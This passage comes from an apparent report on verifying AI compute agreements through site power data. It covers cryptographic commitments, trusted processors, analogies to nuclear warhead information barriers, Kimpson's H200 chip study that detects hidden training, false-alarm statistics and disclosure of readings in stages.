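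The processor can also let the operator reveal five minutes of the day without revealing the rest. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing each of the day's 288 five-minute stretches separately, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To reveal one stretch, the operator supplies that stretch's readings and random number, along with at most nine other hashes. The verifier can recalculate the final hash from these.

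| Part of the design | What the verifier must trust | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Meter | It measures all the site's power, and nobody has altered it or copied its key | It doesn't secretly record faster or transmit by radio |
| Processor | It ran the agreed test on the meter's readings | It keeps no copy that the verifier could retrieve |
| Commitment | The operator can't find different readings that match it | It doesn't reveal the readings |
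| Signed message | Only this processor could have signed it | It carries nothing except the agreed contents |
| Opening in a dispute | The operator still has the readings | The verifier can't demand more than the rules allow |

The commitment requires the least trust, because it depends on well-studied mathematics rather than a particular device. However, it preserves whatever the meter recorded, true or not. If the site also draws power through a cable that the meter doesn't measure, the commitment won't reveal it. The operator could also claim to have lost the readings. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and the parties could treat missing readings the same way.

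The verdict is one bit, but the signed message also includes a signature and a commitment that are hundreds of bits long. A dishonest processor could choose its random numbers to hide a little data in them each day. The operator can reduce this risk by supplying some of the randomness itself and requiring a type of signature that involves no random choice.

Timing can leak information too. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, gives the example of a radiation detector whose short counting time would indicate a strong source. A power verdict should therefore leave the site at the same time every day, whatever the readings were.

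Some commercial chips already have trusted execution environments, which Gloria Z describes as isolating a program from the rest of the machine, hashing it when it starts, and signing the hash with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. The verifier could use the signed hash to check that the processor had loaded the agreed test.

But the hash doesn't show that the test is correct, and settings left out of the hash could change what the program does. Anyone with access to the manufacturer's keys could forge a valid report without having the chip. The operator would also house the processor, so it could try to extract secrets from the wiring. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call for tamper protection that can withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem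 is that outsiders can't audit the hardware.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, might remove the need for the verifier to trust the processor. The operator could run the test on its own computer and prove that the committed readings passed, so the meter would be the only device at the site that the verifier had to trust. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine commitments with proofs of this kind to track warheads.

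Gloria Z warns that zero-knowledge proofs slow language model inference by several orders of magnitude. A power test is a much smaller calculation than inference. The rhythm tracker, for example, processes 6,000 readings for each five-minute stretch in its standard set-up. Proofs for power readings may therefore be practical, but this is inferred from the size of the task rather than shown by experiment.

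### Attributes and templates

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. They want to know whether a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that could confirm this would also reveal the warhead's design. Weapons laboratories developed information barriers to solve this problem.

Yan and Glaser review two kinds of test in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. An attribute test compares an item's general properties with agreed thresholds. The Russian AVNG device, for example, checks whether plutonium is present, whether there is more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. A template test compares the item's radiation with a recording from another item that the parties accept as genuine.

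Power data can be used for both attribute tests and template tests. Checking whether the site used less than 2,200 MWh today is an attribute test, as is checking the rhythm tracker's score against a limit. Comparing the power draw with recordings of the declared work is a template test.

Attribute tests are easier to agree on because the thresholds can be public, the parties can try the device on an item that isn't secret, and the device doesn't have to store sensitive data between inspections. But anything that meets the thresholds will pass. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat, but a template requires a genuine item to record and a way to protect the recording.

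Inspectors could choose the reference warhead at random from missiles in service, where a state would have little reason to keep fakes. There is no such assurance with a data centre, because its operator can change what the chips are doing within seconds. The verifier therefore has to know what was running while it made the recording.

A template doesn't have to be detailed. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) notes that TRIS, an American system, confirms the identity of plutonium components in closed containers using only 16 numbers, each a measurement for one range of radiation energy. This is much coarser than most power traces. It works partly because a component emits much the same radiation from one day to the next, whereas a data centre's load changes with its customers and software.

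Yan and Glaser also describe an attempt to avoid measuring the secret. The warhead's owner loads the detectors with the negative of the neutron image it expects. A genuine warhead then cancels the negative, so the inspector sees a blank result and learns nothing about the design. Power readings probably couldn't work this way, because an inference site never produces exactly the same trace twice.

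### Who inspects the device last

Making an accurate instrument has been easier than getting both sides to trust it. Yan and Glaser report that a system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory correctly distinguished 16 types of weapon and component in a blind test, but that nobody seems to have combined it with an information barrier. Work on AVNG began under an initiative that ran from 1996 to 2002, and its developers didn't demonstrate the finished device until June 2009.

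*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains why certification and authentication conflict. The host, whose weapons the device measures, must certify that the device cannot leak secrets. The monitoring party must authenticate the device, which means confirming that its results are true. Either task is fairly simple alone, but each party wants to inspect the device in private after the other has finished with it.

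The host and the monitoring party first design the device together. The host certifies several identical copies, and the monitoring party chooses one at random for use and takes at least one other home to examine. Both parties test the chosen copy together before the inspection. The host can't know which copies the monitoring party will examine, so altering any of them is risky.

The risk depends on how many copies there are and how many are dismantled. Suppose there are ten copies, and dismantling an altered one always exposes the change. If the monitoring party uses one copy and dismantles another, the host's best strategy is to alter five. It succeeds if the copy in use is altered and the dismantled one isn't, which has a probability of 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the monitoring party dismantles three, the host's best strategy is to alter two, and its chance of success falls to about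 13%. Dismantling more can't reduce the chance below 10%, because the host could alter a single copy and hope that the monitoring party chose it for use. A larger batch would lower that limit.

Testing the device from the outside isn't enough, because Tolk warns that a hidden switch can make equipment behave correctly during tests and give false results in real use. Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter, and comparing them with a trusted copy under X-rays or a microscope. The monitoring party has to do this before the device measures anything secret, since the host won't let the device leave afterwards. Likewise, an operator would probably want to destroy a used power processor on site.

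The United Kingdom and Norway tested many of these procedures in mock inspections. In the 2008–2009 exercise, radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed hosts, and the British team played the inspectors. According to NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), the teams used their jointly designed information barrier four times, and it gave the expected answer each time. But they only pretended to authenticate the equipment, and their measurements could not prove that the object was the declared weapon.

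The second exercise took place in 2010 at a British nuclear weapons site, where the hosts had been told to put security first. The Norwegian inspectors chose two random samples of the seals they planned to use. They took one sample away for destructive testing, and the hosts carried the other in a clear plastic bag so that both teams could watch it. Even so, both lost sight of those seals at times before they could use them.

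Later work improved the instrument. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes measurements of real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and further tests on standard samples in 2014. The researchers could estimate error rates in the laboratory but still had to work out how to interpret a pass or a fail for an unknown item in the field.

*Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a US–UK exercise in which the two teams' different expectations about procedure also caused confusion and friction. For instance, the inspectors hadn't expected to have to justify their authentication tasks. An AI agreement would need to settle such details before anyone installed a meter.

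A power meter would be easier to test than a warhead detector. The parties could connect an electrical load of known size, whereas a realistic test of a warhead detector requires kilograms of plutonium at the host's own site. But a warhead inspection lasts days, while a power meter would have to work for years in a building that the operator controls. In the first UK–Norway exercise, some seals began to peel off the painted walls during the visit. NORSAR notes that, given enough time, a host with the resources of a state could exploit any weakness.

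MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both parties want the agreement to succeed, so their procedure may not be enough against an operator that has already decided to cheat.

### A template for one chip's declared work

The closest experiment to a template test for AI is Kimpson's study of the supply current of one Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters, and the declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling.

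The method has four steps:

1. Software divides the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each. They describe the pattern of the current rather than its strength.
2. An algorithm called an isolation forest learns from windows of declared work. It divides the windows again and again at random, and gives a high score to any window that is easy to separate from the rest.
3. Kimpson sets the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceed in separate recordings of declared work.
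4. During monitoring, a new window starts every second. The alarm starts when three of the last five windows are above the threshold, and stops after five in a row below it.

The algorithm was given no examples of training, disguised or not, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in which training was hidden by any of five methods. On the test day, training alternated with declared inference in 188 scored episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them. For the 141 that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. The other 47 began while an alarm was already on.

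The false alarm rate is harder to judge. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent only about 28 minutes generating answers, with no false alarms, which is too short to rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour during that kind of work. The test day included no declared prompt reading.

The margin was also thin, with declared work scoring from 0.39 to 0.68 and hidden training and other undeclared work scoring from 0.66 to 0.71. A reference recorded in one session worked poorly on other days. In a small side experiment, a reference made from four minutes of answer generation flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own session. The main reference covered several sessions and did not have this problem with answer generation.

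A verdict on a whole site would need much more testing. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so the processor would have to combine evidence from many chips before giving a verdict. A site's main meter would also lose the fast detail in these recordings, so a site-wide template would have to use slower patterns.

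An alarm from a template test means only that the chip did something unlike the declared work, which need not be training. In Kimpson's tests, undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The verdict alone therefore doesn't show whether the operator broke the rules or forgot to declare a routine job.

### When the reference recording is wrong

A template test can fail because its reference is incomplete or because the operator has corrupted the reference. Kimpson divides these failures into loud ones, in which declared work sets off alarms, and silent ones, in which the monitor misses hidden training and declared work sets off no alarms.

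The algorithm learns from some of the reference recordings, and the rest set the threshold. If a declared workload is missing from both sets, the failure is noticeable because the unfamiliar work scores above the threshold. If it is missing only from the learning set, the failure can go unnoticed. The work still scores high, but those scores now help set the threshold, raising it until hidden training can score below it.

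| Reference | Hidden training on the test day | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Only answer generation in both parts | 164 of the 188 episodes began during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Only answer generation for learning; idling also used to set the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

The last case can happen without any cheating. If an inspector recorded idling for one purpose but forgot it for the other, the monitor would seem to work perfectly while detecting nothing.

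Training in either part of the reference also caused silent failures, so an operator's long series of clean verdicts isn't evidence that the device works.

A single sample of known training was enough to reveal the incomplete reference. The working monitor flagged every window of the sample, while the monitor with incomplete learning recordings flagged 0.17% of them.

A corrupted reference can pass this check. In one case, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed training that ran alongside inference on the same chip. Ordinary training differs so much from the declared work that it can exceed even a threshold that has risen too far. Kimpson concludes that a sample must resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training it represents. The verifier therefore needs several samples, including disguised ones, and should choose them itself, since an operator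 would prefer ones that are easy to detect.

Kimpson also recommends that the verifier witness the reference recordings to make sure no training takes place during them. This is the same problem as establishing that a reference warhead is genuine, and one answer is the temporary access to code that Scher and Thiergart propose. The work needed to make a reference could be substantial for a company that serves dozens of models, but Kimpson didn't measure how it grows with the number of declared workloads.

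### A year of daily verdicts

Suppose the device gives one verdict a day and each day's errors are independent. For an honest site, a year of verdicts looks like this:

| False-alarm rate per day | Expected false alarms in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.65 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 31% |

The probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>365</sup>, where *p* is the daily false-alarm rate. Keeping this probability below 5% would require a daily rate of about 1 in 7,100. A verifier with 100 honest sites should expect 365 false alarms a year at a daily rate of 1%, and about 37 at 0.1%.

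The rhythm test that accumulates evidence over a day comes close to the lower rate. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, which is 0.15% a day, or roughly one every 22 months. Restarting the test less often would limit false alarms further but slow detection. Each ordinary stretch tends to lower the running product, so after a quiet month the test would need many more suspicious stretches to reach its alarm level.

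A better way to use a series of verdicts is to count the alarms. Suppose the daily false-alarm rate is 1%, and the verifier investigates only if at least three alarms occur in a 30-day period. An honest site would trigger an investigation in about 0.3% of periods, or about once in 25 years. If a site trained secretly for all 30 days and the test caught 90% of such days, the verifier should expect 27 alarms.

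Requiring three alarms would miss short violations, because one or two days of training couldn't produce that many. That may be acceptable for a rule against large training runs, which take weeks. A faulty pump could also cause a false alarm every day until somebody repaired it, so the verifier still needs a way to find out what caused a series of alarms.

### What a bare verdict can't settle

A "not consistent" verdict could result from hidden training, an undeclared but harmless job, a new cooling pump or a faulty meter. The verdict doesn't identify the cause, and the verifier can't examine the readings to find out. An honest operator can't use the readings to clear its name unless it can prove they are genuine. If researchers later discover a disguise that the test misses, the verifier can't go back and recheck earlier "consistent" verdicts.

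The verifier could ask the device more questions, but each answer leaks up to one more bit. A fixed daily test can leak at most 365 bits in a year, and usually leaks far fewer. Questions are more revealing when the verifier chooses each one based on the earlier answers, as in a binary search. Five such questions about a stored trace could be enough to identify the training cadence.

The hosts in the first UK–Norway exercise had to watch for the same danger. NORSAR notes that several harmless answers can be sensitive together, and suggests that a host might agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen all of them. For a power device, the parties could agree on all the tests in advance, limit the number of questions about any one day, and require both parties' signatures before anyone changes the software.

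### Opening the record in stages

The commitment makes a compromise possible. The device releases a verdict every day and nothing more unless there is an alarm. If the operator can't resolve the alarm at one stage, it discloses a little more at the next. With illustrative choices for a 100 MW site, the stages might be:

| When | What the verifier receives | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | The verdict | 1 bit |
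| After an alarm | Which hours of the day failed the test | 24 bits |
| After the operator offers an explanation | Whether the stored readings fit it | 1 bit for each explanation |
| If doubt remains | Five minutes of readings, ten a second, in 5 MW bins | About 13,000 bits |
| If doubt still remains | An inspection of the work itself | Depends on the inspection |

Baker and colleagues had already suggested responding to ambiguous findings step by step. The commitment adds a guarantee that the readings the operator discloses are the ones the processor tested. Without it, an operator could produce a harmless-looking trace after the alarm.

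The operator can still fit its explanation to the readings, since it has a copy of them. If it blames a 0.8 Hz rhythm on a pump, the stored trace may show that rhythm, but training with the same cadence would produce it too. A better test is to switch the pump off while the meter is running and see whether the rhythm disappears. Staged disclosure therefore works best when the parties can separately check a prediction that follows from the explanation.

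An honest operator would seldom have to disclose much. Even if each of 3.65 false alarms a year led it to release a five-minute stretch, it would release only about four of the year's 105,000 stretches. But those four might not be typical, because unusual activity sets off alarms. The operator may, for example, have been testing new equipment that it especially wanted to keep secret.

The fourth stage risks exposing more at a site that is permitted to train, because five minutes of fast readings can reveal the cadence of a declared run. A site declared for inference should have no large training run to expose, so an honest operator there has less to lose from opening the record than a dishonest one, and a refusal is more suspicious.

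The verifier has an incentive to trigger alarms if each one gives it more data. The agreement therefore has to fix the threshold and the stages in advance, and a third party might have to approve the later stages.

The parties can also open a few stretches of power data at random when there has been no alarm, much like the random checks that Cankaya and Gloria Z describe for AI workloads. Both parties could re-run the test on a second computer in a secure room and compare the result with the processor's. This would give them a chance to catch any false verdicts without the readings having to leave the site.

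The record needs little storage, since ten readings a second at two bytes each take up about 630 megabytes a year. Deciding how long the operator must keep it is harder, because old readings can be useful to both verifiers and spies. The agreement could set a date after which the operator may delete the readings and their random numbers. The verifier would still have the commitments, but nobody could recover the readings from them.
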